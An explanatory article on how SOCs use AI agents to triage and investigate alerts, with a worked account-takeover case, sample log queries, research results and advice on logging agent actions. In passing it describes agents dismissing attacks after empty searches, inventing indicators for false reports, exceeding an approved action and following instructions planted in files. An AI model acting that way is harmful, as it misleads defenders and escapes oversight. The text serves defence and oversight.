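# AI agents and human analysts in security operations centres

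## What a security operations centre does and where AI agents come in

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that an organisation uses to monitor its computer systems, investigate signs of intrusion and respond to them. Banks, hospitals, ministries and manufacturers run their own SOCs or pay an outside company to run one for them. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79 per cent of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common size for a full team is two to ten people. Crowley wrote the study for SANS, a security training organisation, and the software vendor Elastic distributes it.

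Since about 2025, some of these teams have handed part of the investigating to AI agents, though in most places people still do the work as they did before. In this setting, an AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as log searches, until it reaches a result.

### One alert, from record to closure

According to an article by John Hubbard for SANS, every SOC does the same five things: it collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. An invented case shows the order. At 3:10 a.m., somebody signs in to an accounts clerk's email with the correct password, from a country where she has never worked. Twelve minutes later, the same person sets up a rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address.

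Both acts leave an event record, a line of data with the time, the account, the network address and the outcome. The email service sends its records to the central log platform, which collects event records from many systems, makes them searchable and raises alerts. This platform is called a SIEM, short for security information and event management. Different products record the same information in different ways. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of two sources that label the same kind of field "src_ip" and "sourceAddress". Somebody has to set up the platform to convert both labels to one name, and all timestamps to one time zone, before a search can cover both sources together.

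A detection rule is a stored search that the platform runs repeatedly. Here, the rule might look for a successful sign-in from a country new to the account, followed within the hour by a new forwarding rule. When records match, the platform raises an alert, a message that something in the logs may be an attack, and adds it to a queue. Alerts also reach the queue from other sources. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked practitioners what triggers a response from their team, and 86 per cent named alerts from the security software on laptops and servers, 78 per cent named automated alerts from the log platform, and 77 per cent named reports from users. The survey had 444 respondents and commercial sponsors, including the vendor Dataminr.

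A first-level analyst takes the alert from the queue and performs triage, deciding whether to close it or pass it on for fuller investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders whom no rule has caught. In the clerk's case, the Tier 1 analyst looks up the network address, checks whether the clerk is travelling and reads the earlier alerts on her account. She finds no innocent explanation and passes the case to a senior colleague. He searches for activity from the same address on other accounts, works out which messages the intruder opened, and gives a verdict of malicious. The other possible verdicts are benign and undecided.

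The next step is containment, an action that stops an attack spreading. The senior analyst disables the account and ends its open sessions. He can do this at four in the morning because he was authorised in advance. MITRE, in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), advises every SOC to obtain a written charter of its powers from the organisation's executives and to put its response steps and escalation paths into playbooks. A playbook is a fixed sequence of response steps, written in advance and often run by software. The powers matter because containment can disrupt legitimate work. If the clerk was working from a hotel on holiday, the SOC has locked her out of her mail unnecessarily. That would be a false positive, a benign event judged malicious. The opposite error is a missed attack, a real attack judged benign. To close the case, the analyst records the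 verdict and the evidence and, in a well-run team, tells whoever maintains the detection rules whether the rule that raised the alert is worth keeping.

Managers measure how long this chain takes. Time to detect usually runs from the intruder's first act to the alert, and time to respond from the alert to containment, though organisations choose different start and end points. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI agents to SOCs. It reports that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up (median 23), and that a thorough investigation then takes about 75 minutes (median 45). Such averages need careful interpretation, because an analyst who closes every alert at a glance has an excellent response time but will miss attacks. MITRE warns that badly chosen measures can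 encourage harmful practices. The most common measure in Crowley's 2026 survey, reported by 70 per cent of respondents, is the number of incidents handled, which reflects a team's workload but not the attacks it missed.

### More alerts than people can investigate

Estimates of daily alert numbers come largely from surveys that vendors paid for, and they vary widely. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners in North America for Crogl, another seller of AI for security teams. CIO Dive reported that the average organisation in that survey receives 4,330 alerts a day and investigates 37 per cent of them. Prophet's respondents reported a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, though a few very large organisations raised the mean to nearly 1,000. They leave about 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated.

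"Investigate" cannot have the same meaning in the two surveys. According to TechSpective (2026), seven people handle the alerts at the average organisation in the Ponemon study. Thirty-seven per cent of 4,330 daily alerts is about 1,600, or nearly 230 per person. In an eight-hour shift, that allows about two minutes per alert, compared with the 45 minutes that Prophet's respondents typically spend.

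The smaller figures are better evidence of overload. Investigating a hundred alerts at 45 minutes each takes 75 hours, or more than nine full shifts. A team of ten, each working five days a week, can cover about seven shifts a day. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples and assumes that every alert deserves a thorough look, but it suggests that a SOC of ordinary size could not fully investigate an ordinary day's alerts even if its analysts did nothing else. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites the 2025 SANS survey as reporting that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace.

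Nearly all of these alerts are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a filter that correctly dismissed 99 per cent of harmless alerts and never dismissed a real one would still pass on about 100 harmless alerts for each real one. Stricter alerting rules would shorten the queue, but some intrusions would then raise no alert. The Australian Cyber Security Centre observes that security teams more often collect too much than too little.

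People who face such a queue every day find ways to shorten it. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alert or skim by the tool's severity score, and so can miss an intruder whose traces score low. In Prophet's survey, 40 per cent of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to review its alerts. Sixty per cent said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data or running systems at risk. Prophet sells a remedy for this problem, so its percentages deserve some suspicion. But the Australian guidance, from government agencies with no product to sell, also describes "alert fatigue" and the real incidents that teams miss because of it.

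### From fixed playbooks to agents

The response steps were automated first. From the mid-2010s, vendors sold software called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs playbooks that follow the same steps in the same order every time. For the clerk's alert, a playbook might look up the network address in a list of known malicious ones, fetch her job title and her manager's name, and attach both to the alert. If the address is on the list, the playbook would then disable the account. If not, it would end and leave the alert for a person.

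For about a decade, software has been able to lock people out of their accounts without human approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that playbooks in security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms can automate steps such as isolating machines, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt services, and it considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

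Chat assistants followed in 2023, when Microsoft announced Security Copilot. An analyst could ask a language model to explain an alert, summarise a report or draft a log search. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025), a survey by a Microsoft security researcher, describes the limits of text-only systems. They could not fetch logs, kept no memory between questions and sometimes invented facts, so analysts could treat their answers only as advice. Connecting the model to tools let it fetch logs and made agents possible.

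The security vendor Vectra AI, in *Agentic SOC explained*, traces the earliest datable public use of the label "agentic SOC" to 28 April 2025, when a cloud vendor promised in an announcement nine kinds of agent for work from alert triage to malware analysis. Vectra then checked what customers could get, and found that the cloud vendor's trial documentation in August 2026 offered one agent, for triage and investigation, with a limit of ten runs an hour.

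Playbooks, assistants and agents differ in who chooses the next step. A playbook follows steps its author chose months ago. With an assistant, the analyst chooses each step by asking the next question, even when the assistant can run the search for her. An agent chooses each step itself, based on what the last one returned, and continues until it can offer a verdict. Given the clerk's alert, it might find that the network address has no bad reputation, which is where the playbook stopped, and then look at how the sign-in passed the second security check. The logs show that the help desk registered a new phone for the clerk the evening before, so the agent searches for other accounts with a phone newly registered that evening and finds two.

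The same freedom lets agents fail in a way that playbooks do not. Vinay describes how a wrong early guess leads an agent to run a poor search, whose results then seem to support the guess, so the error gets worse with each step. A gap in a playbook is the same every night, so an engineer can find it. In an October 2025 note republished by the vendor Sangfor, Eric Ahlm and Jeremy D'Hoinne of the market-research firm Gartner judged that SOC agents could support common tasks such as triage but could not replace human operators, and that most of the claimed benefits were still unproven.

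### How many SOCs run agents

The largest adoption figures cover AI in general and do not count agents separately. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of respondents use some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent have made it a defined part of the SOC's work, while 43 per cent use it informally. The Ponemon study found that 57 per cent of organisations with a SOC have deployed AI in it, but did not distinguish agents from chat assistants. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 42 per cent for agents specifically, but this includes organisations "piloting or currently using" them, and a pilot may involve only one engineer with a test account.

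The best current figure for live use comes from Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026), which surveyed 100 security leaders and found that 36 per cent have agents in production. According to a TechCentral article that a Strike48 partner paid for, this group uses agents in production for a single use case, and another 46 per cent are still researching or evaluating them. Strike48 sells agents, and with 100 respondents chance alone could move the result by nine points either way. Prophet's larger survey found a similar level, with 40 per cent running AI in the SOC and 56 per cent evaluating or piloting it, though it asked about AI more broadly.

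Gartner's estimate for 2026 is far lower. The vendor Dropzone AI reports it as 1 to 5 per cent market penetration for SOC agents, compared with 20 to 50 per cent for AI assistants. Gartner's figure for agents is lower partly because it covers stand-alone products and leaves out features inside tools that a SOC already owns. Another reason is probably that security leaders who answer a vendor's questions about agents are more likely than others to have one. About a third of the organisations that take part in such surveys have an agent in live use for at least one task, and the share among all organisations is very likely smaller.

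The SOC-CMM 2026 report, a survey of roughly 200 SOCs, found that the use of AI agents rose 118 per cent in a year, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) by the agent vendor Conifers. The article does not give the starting level. But only about 10 per cent of the SOCs reported excellent value from AI of any kind, and 19 per cent reported good value.

SOCs that use AI differ widely in what they let it do. Among the AI users in Prophet's survey, 57 per cent require a person to review every verdict before an alert closes. Thirteen per cent confine the AI to reading and triage, and 44 per cent let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Thirty per cent let it take low-risk actions alone, and another 13 per cent also allow medium-risk ones. None let it work entirely unsupervised. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, found that 7 per cent of AI users call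 their deployment fully autonomous, but he asked about AI anywhere in cybersecurity, not just in SOCs. In a survey by the vendor Darktrace, executives were more likely than people in other roles to believe that AI acts with high autonomy in their SOC.

In Strike48's survey, 84 per cent of leaders agree that agents should do first-level work, but only 22 per cent are ready to automate even its basic tasks fully. The clerk's case helps explain their hesitation. If an agent wrongly disables her account, she will phone in the morning and somebody will restore it. If it wrongly closes the alert as benign, perhaps nobody will look again, and the intruder will keep reading the invoices. If it reaches the correct verdict at 3.30 but has to wait for a person, the intruder can use the account until that person wakes up. Practitioners therefore disagree about which decisions an agent may take before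 a person has looked at the alert. Some would let agents act at once, others insist on human approval first, and a third group would extend an agent's authority one type of action at a time.

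## How an AI agent investigates an alert

An agent investigates an alert in a loop. Software around the language model gives it the alert and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, usually for a log search. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a verdict or reaches its search limit. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting".

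### The clerk's alert, search by search

The alert about the accounts clerk's email reaches the agent at 3:23 a.m., a minute after the forwarding rule appeared. It contains little more than an account, a network address, a country, two timestamps and the name of the detection rule.

Some searches are the same for every alert, so ordinary software can run them before the model starts. Elastic, which runs its own SOC on the log platform it sells, built a fixed program that queries more than 20 sources and writes the results into a note for the agents. The note covers the person's role, location and computers, their sign-ins from the past week, and every alert on the same person, machine or address from the past 72 hours. For the clerk, it would list a head-office job, one company laptop, no earlier sign-in from abroad and no other alerts.

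From this the agent forms hypotheses. The clerk may be travelling. She may be at home, with her traffic leaving through a VPN (a service that relays a connection through a server elsewhere). Or somebody else may have her password. Each explanation predicts different records, and the agent's first search looks for her usual pattern. Here it is in the style of Elastic's query language, with invented field values:

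```
FROM logs-signin*
| WHERE user.name == "clerk" AND @timestamp > NOW() - 90 days
| STATS sign_ins = COUNT(*) BY source.geo.country_name, device.id
```

The query takes the sign-in records, keeps the clerk's from the last 90 days and counts them by country and device. It returns 188 sign-ins from her home country on her laptop and phone, and one from abroad on a device that appears nowhere else. A business trip with her own laptop is now out of the question. A holiday and a borrowed computer would still fit, as would an intruder. The agent turns to the VPN:

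```
FROM logs-signin*
| WHERE source.ip == "203.0.113.40" AND @timestamp > NOW() - 30 days
| STATS sign_ins = COUNT(*) BY user.name
```

The search returns only the clerk's name. This rules out a company VPN, because dozens of colleagues would share its address. An intruder can use a different address for each account, so the search does not show that nobody else is affected, though the agent could easily conclude that it does.

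Agents often dismiss alerts too readily when their searches find nothing. A search can come back empty for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a time window that is too short or a field name that differs between products. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company logs through a working log platform and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. A ReAct agent dismissed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3 per cent when at least one did. Alerts with few records around them may be harder to judge, so the empty searches may not explain the whole gap. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

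The clerk's company requires a second check at sign-in, a code sent to a phone. A stolen password alone would not have been enough, so the agent looks for changes to her registered phones:

```
FROM logs-identity*
| WHERE user.target.name == "clerk"
    AND event.action == "phone.registered"
    AND @timestamp > NOW() - 30 days
| KEEP @timestamp, user.name
```

The one result is from 6:40 the evening before, when a help-desk employee registered a new phone for her. She may have bought one. But somebody may also have rung the help desk, pretended to be her and had their own phone put on the account, which would explain how an intruder passed the check. To separate the two, the agent asks whose phones the help desk registered that evening:

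```
FROM logs-identity*
| WHERE event.action == "phone.registered" AND user.name == "helpdesk"
    AND @timestamp > NOW() - 12 hours
| KEEP @timestamp, user.target.name
```

The agent finds two more accounts in the finance department that had new phones added within half an hour of hers. One new phone would be ordinary, but three in one department in one evening look like a campaign. Finally, the agent searches those two colleagues' sign-ins and finds that someone opened one of the accounts at 2:50 a.m. from another address at the same hosting company. Its earlier search missed this sign-in because it covered only the exact address.

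The agent sensibly stops here, because it cannot tell from any log whether the clerk herself called the help desk. Further searching would add little, and a person can find out by ringing her on the number in her personnel file. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied often stopped too early when dismissing alerts. Their ReAct agent ran an average of 0.92 searches that returned results before dismissing an alert, and 1.24 before passing one on. An agent should search more before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, because a dismissed alert may never get a second look.

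The agent then returns a verdict of malicious, with 95 per cent confidence, and proposes disabling both accounts and removing all three phones. A useful report also lets the analyst check the work. One of Elastic's agents must give its verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent and a reason of at most 50 words, followed by its findings and the text of every search it ran. An analyst can rerun the search on the help desk in a few seconds. The confidence figure is harder to check, because the model writes it in the same way as the rest of the report. Finding out whether verdicts given with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 times out of 100 requires counting how many were correct.

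Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues. One method of self-review changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In most of these reversals, the agent had only reread the old records and found no new ones.

### One agent or a team

Some designers therefore divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and its own view of the evidence. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) describe an early example they built at George Mason University and the vendor Fluency Security. An orchestrator agent coordinates the others. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and picks one or more written procedures that fit it, such as the one for sign-ins from two distant places. For each procedure, an evidence agent queries the logs and user records. A reasoning agent then compares the findings and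 writes the report. If any one procedure gives grounds for escalation, the alert goes to a person.

The clerk's case shows why that rule matters. CORTEX's procedure for impossible travel compares sign-ins within an eight-hour window. If the clerk last signed in at 5:20 p.m., nearly ten hours before the intruder, this procedure would not flag the intruder's sign-in. Another procedure escalates whenever an established user gains a new sign-in method. If the alert included the new phone, CORTEX would escalate it for that reason alone.

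To test CORTEX, Wei and colleagues collected several thousand investigations from working SOCs, covering about ten scenarios in cloud services, file sharing and laptops. They replaced names and addresses with pseudonyms and kept the analysts' steps, the tool outputs and the final decisions. They compared CORTEX with a single model that read only the alert, and with a single agent that had the same tools. The F1 score in the table, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of escalated alerts that warranted escalation with the share of alerts warranting escalation that the system escalated.

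| System | F1, alerts needing action | Reported false-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 s |
| Single agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 s |

The team did better on both measures of quality and used nearly six times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill model use) as the single agent with tools. The gain is hard to interpret because the paper computes its false-positive rate on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", a phrase that would ordinarily describe missed attacks. The paper also lists recall, the share of real threats caught, among its measures but gives no figure for it, so readers cannot tell how many attacks each system missed.

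The other difficulty is that CORTEX's evidence agents follow hand-written decision rules with calibrated thresholds. For instance, CORTEX escalates a Microsoft 365 sign-in only if it has a risk score above 1,000 and there has been other recent high-risk activity. Some of CORTEX's advantage may come from these rules rather than from dividing the work among agents, and the experiment didn't test a single agent that follows the same rules.

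Later work has changed what the agents do and how they learn to do it. *From Investigation Failures* proposes AIDA, a team of agents set up to disagree. A Strategist asks for evidence, an Executor runs the searches, and the Strategist then commits to a verdict. An Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides or orders another round. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it, so an empty search is no longer enough. On the benchmark its designers built, AIDA missed far fewer attacks than the single agents did.

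*I2C-GRPO* (2026) notes that CORTEX's agents get their roles from prompts alone. It instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, in a team of agents that triages alerts about denial-of-service attacks. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) aims to avoid exposing private data. Its agents write log searches with placeholders in place of real identifiers, so analysts can use the searches on their own platform while the model never sees the originals. Vendors have also begun to sell teams of agents. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Elastic released a technical preview of six agents that triage alerts, hunt for threats, tune detection rules and attach evidence to each action they propose.

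A team of specialised agents can cost less than a single agent. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compared specialised agents with one general agent that could load any of 14 sets of instructions. Investigating an alert from a Windows computer cost $0.69 with the specialists and $3.42 with the generalist, the opposite of CORTEX's result. The two single agents worked very differently, though. The one in the CORTEX test made 1.3 tool calls per alert before answering. Elastic's generalist spent more than half of its model calls deciding what to do next, and each call was billed for the whole conversation so far.

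In a smaller test, Jewitt gave four alerts from Apple computers to the generalist and to one specialist whose prompt spelled out the method. The specialist averaged four model calls and 41 seconds, and traced where the suspicious program had come from in all four cases. The generalist averaged 12 calls and 148 seconds, and did so in two of the four. Jewitt acknowledges that four alerts are very few. But a single agent handled each alert in both setups, so the reduction in calls and time came from explicit instructions, not teamwork. Elastic later shortened its specialists' runs too, from up to 19 model calls to between seven and nine for the same work.

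### How Elastic and Anthropic use agents on themselves

Elastic's SOC first used agents that looked at little beyond the alert and related logs. Their verdicts were right about 60 per cent of the time. They also wrote long summaries, which analysts stopped reading because checking a wrong paragraph took longer than doing the triage. In August 2026, Elastic reported that the agents' verdicts were now right 92 per cent of the time, with the same model.

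The engineers had added three kinds of context for the agents. The first is the investigation guide for the rule that fired, in which the rule's author explains how to judge its alerts. The second is information from the personnel system, such as whether the person joined within the last 90 days, is about to leave, or works in a higher-risk department. The third is the past 30 days of closed cases on the same rule, with the analysts' reasons for closing them.

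Three agents use this material in turn. A Pattern Finder, which has no tools, compares the new alert with past cases and writes a summary. An investigating agent reads the summary, follows the guide, searches the logs and reaches a verdict. A Summarizer, which also has no tools, turns the result into a short comment for the analyst. Because the Pattern Finder has no tools, it runs faster, and an attacker who plants instructions in a log record has less to exploit.

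Suppose the rule that flagged the clerk had fired 50 times in the past month, and travelling employees had caused 48 of those alerts. That history makes a harmless explanation more likely before the agent examines any evidence. A good guide would correct for this with a one-line instruction to check for newly registered phones.

Elastic measures its AI's accuracy by how often analysts agree with it. Analysts must choose a reason when closing a case, and a dashboard compares that reason with the AI's verdict. This takes little effort and covers everyday work, but it counts a case as correct when the analyst and the agent make the same mistake. Analysts can read the AI's summary before they choose, and a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" now lets them agree in one click. The agents also read analysts' earlier choices on the same rule, so they may have become better at predicting those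 choices as well as at recognising attacks. If 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were harmless, an agent that always answered "harmless" would score 96 per cent while missing the two that were not.

The rise also coincided with the launch of the three-agent arrangement, so context may not explain all of it. The rise is good evidence that analysts now find the verdicts usable, but much weaker evidence about missed attacks. Elastic has nevertheless gone further and let AI close 12 per cent of cases on its own, according to Elastic's *Articles by Maggie Musquez*.

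In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described its own system, CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence). One of its two parts, CLUE Triage, examines every alert before an analyst sees it. It labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score. Besides logs, it can read the company's chat messages, internal documents and code. If a team discussed planned maintenance in chat, for example, CLUE can connect that conversation to a burst of unusual activity on a server.

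CLUE Investigate answers questions that analysts ask in plain English. An orchestrator divides each question among sub-agents that search databases in parallel, then combines their findings. A session averages 25 tool calls, including nearly 11 queries, and investigations that once took hours finish in three to four minutes. Over 30 days, CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, which suggests a little over a thousand sessions. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken people 1,870 hours.

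Anthropic also reports that the proportion of false positives fell from roughly one alert in three to 7 per cent. This helps the people who read the alerts, but a filter can achieve it either by discarding harmless alerts or by discarding too many alerts of every kind. Anthropic says its team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed and how often it misses something they would have caught.

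The two companies disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. Elastic writes the method into the prompt because it wants the same investigation every time. Jackie Bow, who leads the CLUE team, prefers to limit Claude's tools and data but let it choose the strategy. Claude has sometimes found context that her team's procedures would have missed. It may also investigate the same alert differently on different days, which her team considers an advantage.

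The experiment by Tsegai and colleagues gives her view some support. Between them, their five methods flagged 199 of the 225 attack alerts, far more than any single method did, though they also flagged 143 harmless ones. But an organisation gains from this variety only if it runs several investigations and compares them, as Anthropic is now trying. If it runs only one, the agent may check the clerk's new phone one night but not the next.

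### How analysts' corrections reach the agent

A language model retains nothing from one case to the next unless somebody builds a way to store it, so it can't otherwise learn from a misjudged alert as a human trainee does when a colleague points out the mistake.

Elastic does this with its case records and leaves the model unchanged. When closing a case, the analyst records a reason and can also tick a box to mark the AI as wrong and explain why. When the same rule fires again, the Pattern Finder reads these entries alongside the AI's earlier verdicts. If the AI has repeatedly called harmless alerts suspicious, the Pattern Finder can point this out to the investigating agent before the investigation starts. Engineers also use the entries to revise prompts.

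The method is simple, and anyone can inspect what the agent was told. However, the lookup covers only 30 days, so the agent loses the lessons from rare kinds of attack unless somebody writes them into the guide or the prompt. The Pattern Finder is also instructed to treat the analyst's choice as the truth. If an analyst had wrongly closed an alert like the clerk's as "travel" three weeks earlier, the agent would treat that mistake as a precedent.

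*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the agent as an apprentice so that it can learn more than closure reasons record. Much of what analysts know is tacit, meaning that they use it without having put it into words. An analyst at the clerk's company might know that the finance department replaces its phones every September but never think to write it down. The agent would work on real cases beside an analyst, who would question its answers, correct them and explain why.

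The software keeps transcripts of the conversations, and a researcher trained in anthropology sits in the SOC and takes notes on what the transcripts leave out. The team turns both into what it calls learning signals. It would use some of these to improve prompts or build a searchable store of knowledge, and others to train the model further. The updated agent then goes back into use, and the cycle repeats.

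So far this is mostly a plan. Albanese and colleagues tried a prototype on ten real tickets at a university SOC. It used an open model of about 20 billion parameters, which ran on local machines to keep the data private. The prototype found relevant threat intelligence for eight of the tickets. In the other two, it invented network addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, looked them up with its tools and based incorrect reports on the results. The researchers could trace the error because they had logged every tool call. The pilot shows that an agent can help prepare a ticket, but it did not test the central idea of learning from corrections, which the prototype does not yet do.

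The paper warns that an agent trained on an analyst's corrections may reinforce that analyst's biases. It proposes that the embedded researcher review every exchange before it enters training. That is feasible for ten tickets, but large SOCs handle thousands a day and, according to the paper, will probably need automatic filters that nobody has built yet.

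## Recording agents and people in one log platform

Albanese and colleagues could explain their prototype's two false reports because they had logged every tool call. A SOC that runs agents every day needs such records all the time, and it has good reason to keep them in the log platform that already holds people's activity. One reason is to supervise the agents. If the SOC discovers a missed attack, it has to find out which agent closed the alert, which searches that agent ran and which other alerts it judged on similar grounds.

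The other reason concerns agents outside the SOC. Employees in sales, purchasing and software development may give agents access to their mail and files. These agents can sign in at odd hours from data centres and read hundreds of documents in a minute, as an intruder with a stolen password might. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting attacks run by AI, expect attackers' agents to blend in with legitimate ones. Most agents today have no lasting identifier that defenders can check, so the log platform has to supply the context needed to tell them apart.

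### What each record has to hold

A useful record of an agent's action has nine parts. The table shows each part for one action in the clerk's case, in which the agent disables her email account after an analyst accepts its proposal.

| Field | Example | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The senior analyst on call | Identifies who answers for the action |
| Agent | Triage agent 07 | Separates the agent's work from the analyst's |
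| Credential | A token valid for 15 minutes | Finds everything done with the token if somebody steals it |
| Tool call | "Disable account", with all its settings | Gives the exact command |
| Target | The clerk's email account | Finds every other action on the account |
| Evidence read | Identifiers of the records its searches returned | Reveals whether the agent saw the new phone |
| Model version | The model's full name and release date | Finds other verdicts by the same version |
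| Approval | Accepted by the analyst at 3:41 a.m. | Establishes whether a person agreed beforehand |
| Linking identifier | Case 5127 | Brings all the records of the case together |

The approval entry should repeat the exact action the analyst approved. Otherwise an agent could get approval to disable one account, disable two, and leave a record in which both appear authorised.

Existing formats cover only part of this list. Microsoft's log platform, Sentinel, has a format for agent events with fields for the person, agent, application, model, tool, session and the model's "thought process". The format has no dedicated field for an approval, the credential or a file that the agent opened. A SOC can put these into a catch-all field, but two products may then label them differently. The format, at version 0.1.0, requires only seven general fields, such as the start time and product name. It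 recommends the agent's identifier and leaves the person's optional, so a valid record may contain neither.

Developers can make software record approvals. Microsoft documents an agent that logs its approval decisions in the same place as its tool calls and model calls. However, the Sentinel format has no agreed place for approval decisions.

### A download at two in the morning

Suppose that Deniz Kaya, a buyer in the purchasing department, asks the company's research agent to compare this year's supplier contracts just before she goes home. The agent runs long jobs at night. The log platform receives these five records:

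```
time      user   agent    session  address       action    target
17:52:10  dkaya  -        7f3a     192.0.2.15    request   "compare the 2026 supplier contracts"
02:10:04  dkaya  res-041  7f3a     198.51.100.7  sign-in   file store
02:10:31  dkaya  res-041  7f3a     198.51.100.7  search    /contracts/2026
02:11:02  dkaya  res-041  7f3a     198.51.100.7  download  /contracts/2026 (212 files)
02:26:47  dkaya  res-041  7f3a     198.51.100.7  create    /home/dkaya/comparison.docx
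```

Without the agent and session columns, the last four lines look like theft. They appear to show someone signing in as Kaya at ten past two from a data centre she has never used and downloading 212 contracts within a minute. She made her request more than eight hours earlier from a different address, so an analyst looking at the night's activity would probably not connect it with the download. The analyst could reasonably treat the download as an attack and disable her account, which would be a false positive.

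With the two columns, one search for session 7f3a returns all five lines, and the first is a request from Kaya's own office laptop. The analyst can also compare the request with what followed. Kaya asked about contracts, and the agent opened only contracts. If the fourth line showed the payroll folder, the session would still lead back to her request, but the agent would have gone beyond it, perhaps because someone had planted an instruction for it in one of the files.

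A complete chain does not prove that the activity is harmless. An intruder with Kaya's password could give the agent the same task and let it collect the contracts. The agent's four lines would look the same, so the analyst would have to check which address and device the request came from and whether Kaya remembers making it.

### Linking an action to the request behind it

The research agent, the sign-in service and the file store often come from different companies. Each has to receive the agent's name and session identifier and write them to its own log.

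When an agent opens the file store, it presents an access token, a temporary pass with certain permissions. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* explains that a company may issue the token either to the user or to the agent. If the token names only Kaya, the file store records the agent's downloads as hers. If it names only the agent, and 300 employees share that agent, the file store cannot record which of them made a request. The token therefore has to name both the user and the agent. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, lets developers add details of the agent to the tokens it issues. A separate identity for the agent also lets the SOC cut it off without locking Kaya out of her mail.

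A session identifier connects steps that happen hours apart, but only if every product passes it on. If the file store drops it, the analyst has to match records by account, address and time. That works for one job at night, when little else is happening, but if Kaya has two agents working at once from the same data centre, their downloads become hard to tell apart.

On laptops and servers, security software can record which program started which. If a programmer's coding agent opens a command line, and the command line starts a download tool, the records link the download back to the agent. This works even when the agent keeps no log of its own. In its analysis of a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, Elastic advises against treating everything below a familiar agent as safe, an easy mistake when reading these chains. When an attacker gets code to run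 inside a legitimate program, the resulting commands may appear under that program's own service account. Elastic prefers rules that detect harmful results, such as a process reading stored credentials or contacting an unusual destination, even when a trusted agent started it.

### Common formats are still unfinished

All these links depend on products using the same labels for the same things. The main attempt to agree on labels for security data is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a free, vendor-neutral format. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the log-platform maker Splunk announced it in August 2022, according to *OCSF explained*, an engineer's guest post in VentureBeat. The post also reports that versions 1.5 to 1.7 made it easier to trace an AI assistant's tool calls step by step. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026,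 added fields for the model, the role of each message and the number of tokens.

AWS also expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026, but the ITU did not. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of its June security meeting does not include OCSF among the standards that members approved or moved towards approval. In August, Britain, Amazon and Cisco were still proposing a tenth revision of the draft, in ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026), to align it with OCSF 1.9.0. The ITU also lists a Russian submission on "critical issues" in the text. SOCs can use OCSF now because products already support it, but governments cannot yet cite an ITU standard for it when they write rules.

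Some of OCSF's wording predates AI agents. In the version of the schema published by lmodel, "agent" means a security sensor installed on a computer, so searching that field for AI agents will return antivirus software. In a sample record, the software-security foundation OWASP instead enters the AI agent as a user of the type "AI Agent". The person who gave the agent its task then needs a place elsewhere in the record, which OCSF does not require. According to lmodel, the part of the record that describes who acted is valid with any one of a process, a user, an invoking service, a session or an application.

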